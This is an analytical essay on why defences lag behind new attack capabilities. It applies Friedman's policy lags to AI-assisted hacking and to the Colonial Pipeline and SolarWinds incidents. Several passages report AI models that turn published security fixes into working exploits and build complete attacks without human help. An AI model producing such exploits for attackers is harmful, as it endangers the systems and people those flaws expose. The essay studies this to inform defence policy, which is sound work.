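# The delay between a new attack capability and the decision to defend against it

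## The stages between a new attack capability and a working defence

Attackers often gain new capabilities, such as a way into a widely used program, a cheap method of forging convincing emails, or an AI model that finds software flaws without an expert's help. Defences are rarely ready when a capability appears. Somebody has to notice the threat, somebody with authority or money has to accept that it is real, and other people then have to choose countermeasures and install them. These countermeasures are called hardening, which means changing systems, rules or institutions to make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Examples include a software update, a law on hospital backups and a stockpile of protective masks.

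Societies often take a long time to protect themselves against new dangers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles and began to fall only around 1970, helped by seat belts, airbags, speed limits and safety campaigns. Learning at that pace would be too slow for a threat that spreads within months. Whether a society can respond faster depends on which stages take up the time, because a measure that shortens one stage may not shorten the others.

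### Friedman's lags, carried over to attacks

Milton Friedman examined a similar delay in economic policy. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), he considered whether governments should adjust taxes, spending and the money supply case by case as the economy rises and falls, or rely on automatic rules, such as unemployment payments that rise in a slump. He worried that case-by-case action would come too late. He divided the delay into the time between a need for action and recognition of that need, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects.

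These lags have different remedies. An automatic rule has no recognition lag, since nobody has to diagnose a slump before payments go out. Accurate forecasts could even make the recognition lag negative, because a government could act before the trouble arrived, but Friedman thought forecasters had a poor record. The lag between recognition and action depends on the instrument. A central bank can buy or sell securities very quickly, while a tax change requires new forms and procedures for everyone who collects or pays the tax. Friedman thought legal or administrative reform could do little to shorten the time an action takes to work. He later added that inertia and politics lengthen the lag between recognition and action, in a passage from "The Lag in Effect of Monetary Policy" that the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) reprints.

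The same division works for attacks, with some adjustment:

- The **recognition lag** (R) is the time from the first evidence of a threat open to specialists until those who can order or fund defences accept it.
- The **decision lag** (D) is the time from accepting the threat to choosing specific measures.
- The **implementation lag** (I) is the time from choosing the measures to having them working in most of the systems at risk.

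Friedman himself had no implementation lag. The term here takes in the administrative tail of his second lag, the printing and circulating of forms, together with his third. Added up, the stages give the effective hardening time:

H = R + D + I

The analogy is limited because attackers, unlike recessions, deliberately look for gaps in the defender's timetable. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the gap between when the maker of the Firefox web browser publishes security fixes and when users receive them. They gave the published fixes to GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks. The maker had already recognised each flaw, decided to fix it and written the fix, so the remaining risk to users came entirely from the implementation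 delay, I.

### The window, and two ways to lengthen it

Whether a given H is too long depends on how much time the attackers allow. Let W be the window between the first usable evidence of a capability and attackers' wide access to it. Defenders are ready in time if

H ≤ W

H and W are measured from the same start date, so the choice of date does not affect the comparison. Moving it back by a year adds a year to both and leaves the defenders exactly as late as before. The outcome depends on whether the defences are working in most places before attackers widely have the capability. Problems arise when H and W are measured from different dates, for instance when H is counted from a laboratory's first private test and W from a product launch months later.

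Missing the deadline means a period of exposure, which need not end in disaster. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been free to everyone for years, and that they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Delay is still a concern because defenders depend on the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, while attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan also note, can cause harm without it.

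In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between knowing what AI will let attackers do and attackers widely having that AI. Toner points out that the price of training the best model keeps rising, but once some model has reached a given level of ability, the price of matching it falls steeply. What needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. A government can monitor the leading models by tracking a few giant clusters, but to keep a fixed ability out of reach, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to track more and smaller actors every year. Toner concludes that indefinite restriction would be invasive and ineffective, and that it would be better to use the buffer to strengthen defences.

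She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end with limited restrictions. She includes here the existing pattern in which developers keep the leading models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to start the buffer earlier by forecasting specific capabilities better. Her example is the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons.

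Restrictions and earlier forecasts are not equally useful in this arithmetic. A restriction that delays attackers by three months adds three months to W and leaves H unchanged. A forecast that arrives three months earlier also adds three months to W, but it adds three months to R as well, unless the people who fund defences accept the forecast sooner than they would have accepted the later evidence. If they do not, the buffer is longer on paper but defenders are ready no earlier.

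Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions can gain a few months at most, since competitors match leading models so fast, and that a government determined to gain more time would end up licensing models and controlling what researchers may publish. They say governments are nonetheless tempted by restrictions because they can be decided on faster. The executive can restrict a company on its own authority, whereas hardening a country's hospitals and power grids takes legislation, funding and the cooperation of many agencies. Toner's own caveat is that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and then there may be hardly any buffer to use.

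*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides these measures into two kinds, based on where they act in a sequence of five stages. An AI capability is developed, spreads, is used, causes an initial harm, and then has a wider impact. *Capability-modifying* interventions act on the first two stages, as when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or releases it in stages. *Adaptation* takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the resulting damage. The paper uses the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive email for a particular victim. A company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), teach staff to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gets less of value (remedy).

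In the terms used here, controls on diffusion lengthen W, and H measures how long adaptation takes. Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing the risks, assessing the possible responses, implementing some of them and measuring whether they work. These steps are close to R, D and I, except that the last leads back to the first. Knowing the risk and the remedy is not enough to complete the cycle. They note that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the harm, and they say the usual obstacles are a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination.

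### How long the window is for AI-assisted hacking

Researchers have a rough measure of W, the time between a first demonstration and wide access, for hacking by AI models. The most capable models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and after release the developer can no longer withdraw it or enforce safeguards. The time by which open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability therefore approximates W.

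On 16 October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. They advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests. Six to seven months is also the time from those two OpenAI releases to October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to Ament and colleagues. Measured between release dates, the gap is four or five months.

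Other measurements are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two earlier open-weight models with closed ones and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. The better of the two trailed by four months on short tasks that test single skills. The gap was nearly seven months on simulated attacks against a whole network, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. For general ability rather than hacking, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

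The AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it first to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that models of similar capability had arrived. They included GLM-5.3 because it too could build complete attacks without human help. However, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. So defenders had lost their head start on autonomous attacks in general, but still had a small one on attacks at Mythos Preview's exact level of skill.

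### A hypothetical example

Suppose a new closed model can break into the control systems of water utilities. The ministry in charge takes two months to accept the threat and set money aside, then three months to choose the measures. The utilities need another twelve months to install them in most plants. With these invented figures, H is 2 + 3 + 12 = 17 months. If the window is six to seven months, as Lee and Barry estimated, most plants would get their defences ten to eleven months after attackers get the tool.

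| Case | R | D | I | H | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 3 | 12 | 17 | 10 to 11 |
| Immediate recognition | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 8 to 9 |
| Immediate recognition and decision | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 5 to 6 |
| Immediate recognition, installation in four months | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 to 1 |

Cutting R to zero removes two months of exposure, which is worthwhile for a water utility, but the plants are still late because installation alone takes longer than the whole window. To finish in time with D and I unchanged, the ministry would have to accept the threat fifteen months before attackers had wide access. That is eight to nine months before the closed model existed, so the ministry would have to act on a forecast. This is Friedman's negative recognition lag, and his doubts about forecasters apply to it.

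The example assumes a small R, but recognition can be the longest stage. If the ministry had spent five years doubting the threat, R would be 60 months out of 75, and recognising the threat sooner would save more time than anything else the ministry could do. The figure for I marks the month in which *most* plants have working defences, but a sensible ministry would start with the plants that serve the largest cities, and some of those might be safe well before month 17. Two programmes with the same H can therefore differ greatly in how much damage remains possible during the delay.

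### Fixing the dates in a real case

In practice, the ends of some stages can be dated much more firmly than others. R ends with a binding rule, an order or funding. A speech does not count, because a minister can give one without accepting anything. D ends when the authorities settle on specific measures, usually in the text of a rule or a contract. Often one document marks the end of both stages. An emergency order, for example, may be the first proof that a government takes a threat seriously and also list what operators must do. In such a case, only the total, R + D, can be determined from the record, and any split would be guesswork.

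The end of I is harder to observe. A legal deadline shows when operators were supposed to finish, but only inspections or surveys can show when most of them did. The end of W also needs a definition. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments, so the announcement did not yet mean wide access. A better end date for W is the day anyone could download the model or, for a closed model, the day attackers could reliably get around its safeguards.

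The start date of the delay is the most disputed. Almost every threat is preceded by many hints, and after an attack it is easy to pick out the one that proved right and forget the many that came to nothing. For an AI capability, the candidates include a published forecast, a developer's private test, the release of the first capable model, an outside evaluation and the first real attack. A private test seems too early, since specialists elsewhere cannot see it. The first attack is usually too late, because starting there ignores every earlier warning. A binding rule followed the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack within three weeks but came after years of warnings, so the government's response looks quick when measured from the attack but slow when measured from the warnings.

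A workable rule is to date R from the earliest public evidence that would have let a specialist name the kind of attack and the kind of target. People will still disagree about which evidence is specific enough, so giving R as a range, with the evidence for each end, is more honest than defending a single day. The uncertainty matters less when judging readiness, because the start date cancels out when H and W share it.

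### Warnings given, believed and acted on

Much of the confusion over when the delay starts comes from treating a warning as a single event. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action on AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. On this reading the agencies believed their own warning, yet Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described preparations slowed by infighting in Washington and by confusion in the industry over how to measure AI risk.

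The delay starts no later than the first warning, and often some time before it. R ends only when people who can order or fund a defence believe the threat is real, and the agencies that write warnings often can do neither. Acting on a warning then takes up D and I, and even a strict rule protects nobody until operators have carried it out. Counting the June call to action as a response therefore wrongly suggests that there was almost no delay. If utilities are still unprotected a year later, that does not necessarily mean nobody believed the warning, because officials can believe it and still lack the money or legal power to act.

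Kapoor and Narayanan mention a small case of this. Members of the US Congress wrote to the federal government to urge better coordination against cyber risks, and when the essay was written there was only the letter. The signatories evidently took the danger seriously, but under the definition used here their letter does not mark the end of R, because it bound no one and funded nothing. This definition makes an official who was convinced early but had no budget look slow to be convinced, so R will include some delay that was really caused by a lack of means.

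## Colonial Pipeline: years of warnings, then a rule within three weeks

Colonial Pipeline runs a 5,500-mile system that carries nearly half of the petrol and jet fuel delivered to the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the company found that criminals had locked some of its computers, and it stopped the whole pipeline. Twenty days later the federal government used a power it had held since 2001 to issue its first binding cybersecurity rule for pipelines.

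### Voluntary guidance and early warnings

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, chiefly to protect aviation. Pipelines count as a form of transport, so the agency became responsible for their security too. A 2007 law told TSA to write pipeline security regulations if it thought them appropriate, but it wrote none for the next fourteen years. *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (Parfomak and Jaikaran, 2021), a report for Congress, describes the reviews TSA conducted instead, starting in 2003. One to three TSA staff would visit a large operator's headquarters, interview managers for seven or eight hours and compare the company's practices with TSA's advice. Operators could decline the visit or ignore the advice.

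TSA first issued written guidelines in 2011, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon, 2021), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A Washington Post investigation republished by Stars and Stripes (2021) dates them to 2010. The guidelines dealt mostly with physical dangers, and their example of a computer threat was a rogue employee. Jack Fox, who ran TSA's pipeline programme from 2002 to 2016, tried to hire a couple of cybersecurity specialists in 2008 but never got them. His staff peaked at 14 in 2012. A reorganisation in 2014 left Fox alone in the programme, which still had only six people in 2020.

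In March 2012 a team at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, confirmed that a string of intrusions into US gas pipeline companies belonged to a single campaign that had begun the previous December. The public learned the campaign's full extent only in July 2021, when federal agencies disclosed that Chinese state hackers had targeted 23 operators to develop the ability to damage or disrupt pipelines. By then the campaign had long since made companies realise they were a target, according to an industry official who spoke to the Post.

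Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins sponsored the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which in its first version would have let DHS set binding security standards for all kinds of critical infrastructure. The US Chamber of Commerce and most Republican senators opposed it. The sponsors made the standards voluntary in July, but in August the bill got only 52 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. A second attempt failed in November.

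GAO examined TSA's pipeline programme in reports of December 2018 and June 2019 and made 15 recommendations. It found that TSA ranked pipelines by risk without including information on cybersecurity, and that TSA's plan for responding to pipeline incidents dated from 2010. TSA had also gone more than five years without checking whether companies had fixed the problems its reviews uncovered. TSA agreed with all the recommendations and had carried out 12 of them by June 2021. The other three included work on the risk rankings and the response plan.

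In February 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of DHS, warned of an attack that closely resembled the later one on Colonial. It reported that ransomware had spread from a gas compression facility's office network to its control systems because the operator had not separated the two properly. The pipeline was out of service for two days.

By then TSA and CISA had begun a more thorough review that was still voluntary and dealt only with cybersecurity. TSA first asked Colonial to undergo one in 2020. Colonial put it off because it was moving its headquarters and was under pandemic restrictions. TSA asked again in late March 2021, and the two sides tentatively discussed a date in mid-May.

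### The attack of 7 May 2021

The attackers were affiliates of DarkSide, a Russia-based group that leased its ransomware to other criminals. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. The DarkSide affiliates used one stolen password to get in through an old virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach a company's systems from outside. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told senators that this VPN required no second check, such as a code sent by text message. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Only Needed a Single Password to Disrupt Colonial Pipeline, CEO Testifies* (2021) calls such a check a common safeguard in more recent software.

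The ransomware encrypted computers on the business network, including the billing system. By 11 May, CISA and the FBI had found no sign that it had reached the systems that control the pipeline. According to Parfomak and Jaikaran, Colonial's operators feared that the ransomware might cross into the control systems by a route they did not know about, so they disconnected the two networks, which stopped the flow of fuel.

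Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* recalls another explanation that some news reports gave for the shutdown: the company could not work out how to bill its customers. Colonial denied that this drove the decision and pointed out that the billing system was still down when fuel began to flow again. Colonial could therefore run the pipeline without normal billing, but billing may still have been a concern on the first day.

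The shutdown lasted six days. Drivers hoarded petrol, filling stations across the Southeast ran short, and emergency declarations covered 17 states and Washington, D.C. Blount approved a $4.4 million ransom on the day of the attack. Representative Yvette Clarke complained that the company had consulted no federal agency before paying, depriving the FBI of a chance to track the criminals during the negotiation.

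### The directives of May and July 2021

TSA could respond quickly because it needed no new law. When its administrator decides that transport security requires immediate action, TSA can issue a security directive without public comment or approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security. TSA issued the pipeline directives for a year at a time and can extend them if an oversight board agrees.

The directive of 27 May required each operator of a pipeline that TSA considered critical to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and report any incident to CISA within 12 hours. Each operator also had 30 days to compare its practices with TSA's guidelines, list the gaps and give a timetable for closing them. The directive of 20 July required specific protections against ransomware and other known threats, a plan for recovering from an attack and a yearly review of the company's network design. TSA kept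 the list of protections confidential as sensitive security information.

The May directive ended the recognition lag (R) because it was binding, but it mainly required companies to report and assess. The government did not settle on specific measures until July, so the decision lag (D), counted this way, was 54 days.

### How long recognition took

The length of R depends almost entirely on where the count begins.

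| Starting point | Time to the directive of 27 May 2021 |
|---|---|
| First voluntary guidelines, 2010 or 2011 | 10 to 11 years |
| DHS confirms the intrusion campaign, March 2012 | 9 years 2 months |
| Cybersecurity Act fails in the Senate, August 2012 | 8 years 10 months |
| First GAO report, December 2018 | 2 years 5 months |
| CISA reports ransomware at a gas facility, February 2020 | 1 year 3 months |
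| Attack on Colonial, 7 May 2021 | 20 days |

The guidelines are a poor starting point for measuring the delay. In a January 2011 threat assessment, TSA judged it uncertain whether any terrorist group could carry out a successful cyberattack on control systems, so officials still had grounds for doubt when they issued the guidelines. The Senate vote marks a point in a political dispute, and the evidence about pipelines was already several months old by then. Starting from the GAO report would understate the government's delay, because GAO was criticising TSA's handling of a threat that DHS had confirmed six years earlier.

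That leaves two strong candidates for the start of R, depending on how closely a warning has to match the attack. If a warning that capable hackers were breaking into pipeline companies is enough, R began in March 2012 and lasted just over nine years. If the warning had to concern ransomware that stops a pipeline, R began in February 2020 and lasted fifteen months. The longer figure is the better measure of the government's delay, because most of what TSA ordered in 2021, such as incident reports, recovery plans and reviews of network design, would have been just as useful against the hackers of 2012. Even the shorter figure is 23 times the 20 days between the attack and the rule.

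The end of R can also be disputed, because TSA and CISA began paying for the new cybersecurity reviews in December 2018, and TSA says it expanded its pipeline staff to 34 in 2020. If the first reviews count as acceptance, R ended in December 2018, after six years and nine months, and D took another two years and seven months, while TSA relied on persuasion. On either reading, R and D together lasted nine years and four months, from March 2012 to July 2021.

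### Who knew, and who objected

Most of the people involved knew about the danger. In 2016 the president of the Association of Oil Pipe Lines told Congress that cyber threats to pipelines were increasing. In 2019 the head of the gas pipeline association said hostile states could hide malicious software in a company's systems for long periods. That year the Director of National Intelligence warned publicly that a cyberattack could stop a gas pipeline for days or weeks.

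The dispute was over whether pipeline security should be mandatory. At a House hearing in Florida in 2010, Representative Christopher Carney asked Fox whether pipelines needed regulation. Fox replied that TSA was still working on its partnership with industry. A security director from the energy company NiSource testified that regulations waste resources. Carney worried that nobody would see a problem until something happened, and that people would then ask why the government had not regulated. Tim Conway, who worked at an electric utility in those years and now teaches control-system security, recalls that pipeline companies watched the electricity industry upgrade its systems to meet mandatory standards and did not want to have to do the same.

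Defending the voluntary approach, Fox told the Post that one phone call from TSA could get a company to change something by the next day, whereas a regulation would take far longer. The Chamber of Commerce made a related argument against the 2012 bill, saying that companies would put their effort into satisfying regulators instead of improving security.

The record gives Fox's argument some support. Operators accepted 23 of the new cybersecurity reviews in the first months of 2021, though no rule required them to. But Colonial, which carried more of the East Coast's fuel than any other company, discussed a review with TSA three times in a year and still had not undergone one by the time of the attack. A voluntary system can work well on average and still leave a gap at a company whose failure affects many people. Colonial says it did hire four outside firms to assess its security and increased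 its IT spending by about half from 2017. Nobody knows whether TSA's review would have caught the old VPN.

TSA did not know how well companies had protected themselves. Fox said that his staff asked companies about cybersecurity and believed they were doing the right thing, but lacked the expertise to be sure. TSA did not even track which operators followed its guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). So when the industry told Congress that the partnership was working, TSA had no good data to confirm or refute this. This lack of information probably lengthened the delay more than any doubt about the hackers did.

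The failure of the 2012 bill explains only part of this delay, because TSA already had the legal power to regulate pipelines without a new law. The failure did show how strong the opposition to mandates was, which gave an agency that depended on Congress for its budget a reason to be cautious. TSA used its power within three weeks of the attack, after the shortages had changed the politics.

### A poor fit, and the revision of 2022

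Opponents of regulation had warned that rules would be clumsy, and they were partly right about the July directive. Vasquez (2022), in *How the Colonial pipeline hack galvanized a nation at risk*, reports widespread criticism from industry and security experts that TSA had ignored how much industrial systems differ from corporate networks. An office computer can install an update and restart overnight, but a control system may have to run pumps and valves for months without a break, on decades-old equipment, and a hurried change can itself stop the flow of fuel.

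TSA accepted much of this. In July 2022 it replaced part of the checklist with required results and let each operator propose how to achieve them. *Ratification of Security Directives* (Federal Register, 2023) describes the new version as less prescriptive and dates the oversight board's approval to 19 August 2022. If D ends only when the government has chosen measures that operators can sensibly apply, it lasted about fourteen months from the first directive, not 54 days.

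The earlier delay was partly to blame for the poor fit. Normally, an agency publishes a draft rule for public comment, which gives engineers a chance to point out what will not work. TSA had years to do this before the attack, but afterward it used emergency powers that skip the step. It did consult operators informally, and the department's inspector general found that it considered their comments on the 2021 directives and addressed some of them (DHS OIG, 2023).

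### Still working from temporary directives in 2026

The implementation lag (I) is the hardest stage to measure here. In July 2021 TSA's administrator told the Senate that every company subject to the May directive had filed its 30-day assessment. The companies filed promptly, but the assessments identified gaps, and the number filed doesn't show how many companies had closed them. Two years later the inspector general found that TSA had not ensured that all operators met the requirements on time. The agency had no formal system for following up on operators' actions, according to HSToday's account of the audit. TSA therefore could not reliably date the end of I.

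In January 2024, GAO also found that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them. Later that year, ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* reported that TSA had yet to act on four of GAO's six cybersecurity recommendations.

The inspector general also urged TSA to turn the temporary directives into a permanent rule. TSA had asked for early comments on one in 2022, and TSA (2024) announced a full proposal on 6 November 2024. The rule would cover about 293 operators, 115 of them pipeline systems and the rest railways, transit agencies and bus companies. Pipeline operators would have to:

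- compare their security each year with a target based on a federal framework;
- get TSA's approval for a plan that names the people responsible and the protections they will use;
- test those protections on a schedule and report the results;
- report incidents to CISA within 24 hours.

TSA estimated that the proposed rule would cost $2.14 billion over ten years across all the industries it covers. Comments closed in February 2025, and the rule was still not final in June 2026, more than five years after the attack. The Congressional Research Service says President Trump's orders to reduce regulation may delay it further. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three actions that TSA planned for the fiscal year, on identity cards, drones and background checks for transport workers, but not the pipeline rule. TSA's ordinary rulemaking can be slow even when Congress orders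 it, as with the background checks. The 2007 law that told TSA to consider pipeline regulations also required checks on rail and transit workers by August 2008, and DHS scheduled the final rule on them for November 2026.

Not every part of DHS faces this obstacle. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the department, published a final cybersecurity rule for ships and ports in January 2025, although operators have until July 2027 to submit their security plans. A separate 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which covers far more industries, also still had no final rule in June 2026.

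In the meantime TSA has kept extending the directives. The version that took effect in May 2025 still required operators to carry out a security plan, and in January 2026 TSA sought approval to keep collecting the information that the directives require. Pipeline companies have therefore had binding duties since 2021, unlike in the two decades before. But the duties expire unless officials renew them, so a company deciding whether to buy equipment that will last twenty years cannot be sure that the requirement for it will last as long.

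### Whether the rules cover the weakness the attackers used

The attackers used a stolen password to get in through an old VPN. Colonial then could not be sure its control systems were safe from the infection in its offices, and this uncertainty did more than the VPN to cause the fuel shortage. If the company had trusted the barrier between its networks, it might have kept fuel flowing while it repaired its office computers.

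Operators must now control access to their critical computer systems, separate their networks and monitor them continuously, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary of the current requirements by an industrial security firm. On paper, these rules address both the login that needs only a password, through access control, and the fear that made Colonial shut down, through network separation.

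The protection still depends on how well each operator knows its own systems. Each operator identifies its critical systems and builds its plan around them. An old remote login is easy to leave off that list, especially if nobody remembers that it still works. The directive also covers only pipelines that TSA has designated as critical, so a smaller operator may not have to follow it.

An earlier mandate probably would not have stopped this attack. TSA's obvious option in 2018 was to make its existing guidelines compulsory, but Gordon told the Senate that those guidelines lacked key protective measures. Federal security alerts from 2020 and 2021 told operators to require a second check for remote access, and Colonial could have added one to the old VPN, or switched the VPN off, without a rule. An earlier mandate would more likely have helped by forcing Colonial to undergo the review it kept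 postponing, which would have given outside specialists a chance to find the login before the criminals did.

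## SolarWinds: an attack that went unseen for months

Spies try to stay hidden, unlike the criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, who had to reveal themselves to demand a ransom. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-management software, in 2019 and used its product to enter US government networks the following year. Nobody on the defending side understood what was happening until December 2020. The discovery delay, the time between the start of an attack and its detection by anyone on the defending side, limits how soon an attack can change policy, because officials cannot learn from an attack they do not know about.

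### How the tampered update reached customers

SolarWinds' Orion program lets an IT department monitor the machines on its network, so Orion has access to much of that network. Programmers write Orion's source code, and an automated build process turns it into the finished program. The attackers planted a tool in the build system that inserted a backdoor, or hidden way in, just before release. They left the source code alone, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

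SolarWinds then added its digital signature and put the update on its website. A customer's computer uses the signature to check which company issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. The attackers had altered the update before SolarWinds signed it, so it passed the check. About 18,000 customers downloaded tampered versions between March and June 2020. They were following the standard advice to install updates promptly, as Senator Marco Rubio pointed out at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021).

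FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. It then contacted the attackers' servers in messages disguised as Orion's normal traffic. The attackers ignored most of the 18,000 customers and concentrated on at least nine federal agencies and about 100 other organisations, where they stole login credentials, posed as employees and copied emails and documents. Once they could log in with stolen credentials, they routinely removed the backdoor, which left even less evidence to find.

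### How long the attack went undiscovered

FireEye, a security firm that investigates other companies' breaches, discovered in November 2020 that someone had broken into its own network. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, told senators that almost 100 investigators exhausted every clue except one, which was that the earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running Orion. The update on that server contained 18,000 files, and the team had to work through more than a million lines of low-level code to find the backdoor. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye made it public the next day.

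| Start of the count | Date | Time until 12 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in at SolarWinds, by the latest account | January 2019 | About 23 months |
| First break-in, by the company's early account | 4 September 2019 | 465 days |
| Attackers start inserting the backdoor into Orion | 20 February 2020 | 296 days |
| SolarWinds signs a tampered file | 24 March 2020 | 263 days |

The estimated start date moved earlier as the investigation went on. FireEye first thought the campaign might have begun in spring 2020. Mandia then pointed to October 2019, when the attackers put harmless code into Orion to test whether it would reach the finished product. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the first suspicious activity in September 2019, and CRN's *SolarWinds CEO* gives the exact day. A year later, GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds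 and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), citing the company's chief executive, put the start as early as January 2019. Investigators usually work backwards from the most recent traces, so the first published estimate of how long an attack went undetected is likely to be too low.

The delay was about 23 months by the definition used here. The shorter figure of 263 days matters more for customers, because the attackers could not use Orion against them until SolarWinds released a tampered version.

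### The warning signs of 2020

Several organisations noticed something odd before FireEye did. WIRED reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had spotted unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, FireEye's investigative arm. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion and asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers couldn't find one. The discussions with SolarWinds stopped in July with the traffic still unexplained, and the department bought Orion in August.

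At about the same time, the security firm Volexity traced a break-in at a US think tank to the victim's Orion server. It suspected a backdoor but ended its investigation without finding one. In September another security firm, Palo Alto Networks, noticed unusual activity linked to its own Orion server and contacted SolarWinds, again without result.

The December date is the better measure of when the attack could first have influenced policymakers. Counting the Justice Department's alert as detection would shorten the discovery delay by more than six months, but the department had found only a suspicious server. It did not know that the software's maker had distributed the compromised code to thousands of others, which is the fact that would have mattered to policymakers.

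The missed chance mattered because SolarWinds was still distributing tampered updates in late May. Mandiant's own copy of Orion infected the company's network on 28 July, around the time Mandiant was helping the Justice Department. The department later said that the hackers had access to its compromised email accounts from about 7 May until 27 December, two weeks after FireEye's announcement.

People disagree about how avoidable this was. Mandia told the Senate that a signed update was the last place an investigator would look. Senator Ron Wyden told WIRED that the campaign succeeded only because of "cascading failures" by the government and its industry partners. Mandia's account explains why a single victim would struggle to find the backdoor, but by September three separate investigations had led to Orion servers. Comparing them would have given SolarWinds a much stronger reason to search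 its build system. The Justice Department says it notified CISA of its early breach, but the National Security Agency (NSA) heard about it only in January 2021.

### What was known about supply chains

Hackers had used this method before. In June 2017 Russian military hackers tampered with updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread NotPetya, destructive software that paralysed companies around the world. That summer other hackers inserted a backdoor into CCleaner, a popular program for tidying up computers. More than two million people installed the infected version, and the attackers picked out about 40 machines, mostly at technology companies, for further spying. The SolarWinds hackers likewise infected many customers and exploited a few. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, mentioned the Ukrainian precedent at the Senate hearing, though he thought the scale of the Orion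 operation was new.

Federal agencies also had official guidance on managing risks in their technology supply chains. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, published it in 2015, and the White House budget office required agencies to manage these risks from 2016. Yet GAO found that none of the 23 agencies it reviewed had fully adopted the basic practices, such as keeping track of suppliers and checking them for risks, and 14 had adopted none. GAO published this on 15 December 2020, two days after FireEye's disclosure, but had done the work before the backdoor was discovered.

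For tampered updates, it makes more sense to count the recognition lag from June 2017 to the executive order of May 2021, which is three years and ten months. The binding 2016 requirement could also be read as showing that the government had, on paper, accepted the risk before the attacks of 2017, and that what followed was a failure of implementation. But that requirement covered supply chains in general, including counterfeit parts and untrustworthy manufacturers, and did not make software companies protect their build systems. The discovery delay postponed the moment when a new attack could prompt a decision to defend, but it falls inside the three years and ten months and should not be added to them.

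### What Executive Order 14028 required

On the day of FireEye's announcement, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion. President Biden's Executive Order 14028, signed on 12 May 2021, addressed the wider weakness. It bound federal agencies directly and was meant to reach their suppliers through their contract terms.

**Secure development.** The order required NIST to set out how suppliers should develop software safely, including by keeping build systems separate. Agencies would then buy only from companies that followed these practices. This measure fits the SolarWinds attack most closely of all, because the attackers worked inside the build system. The budget office did not tell agencies to collect signed statements of compliance from suppliers until September 2022, and CISA did not release the standard form until March 2024, almost three years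 after the order.

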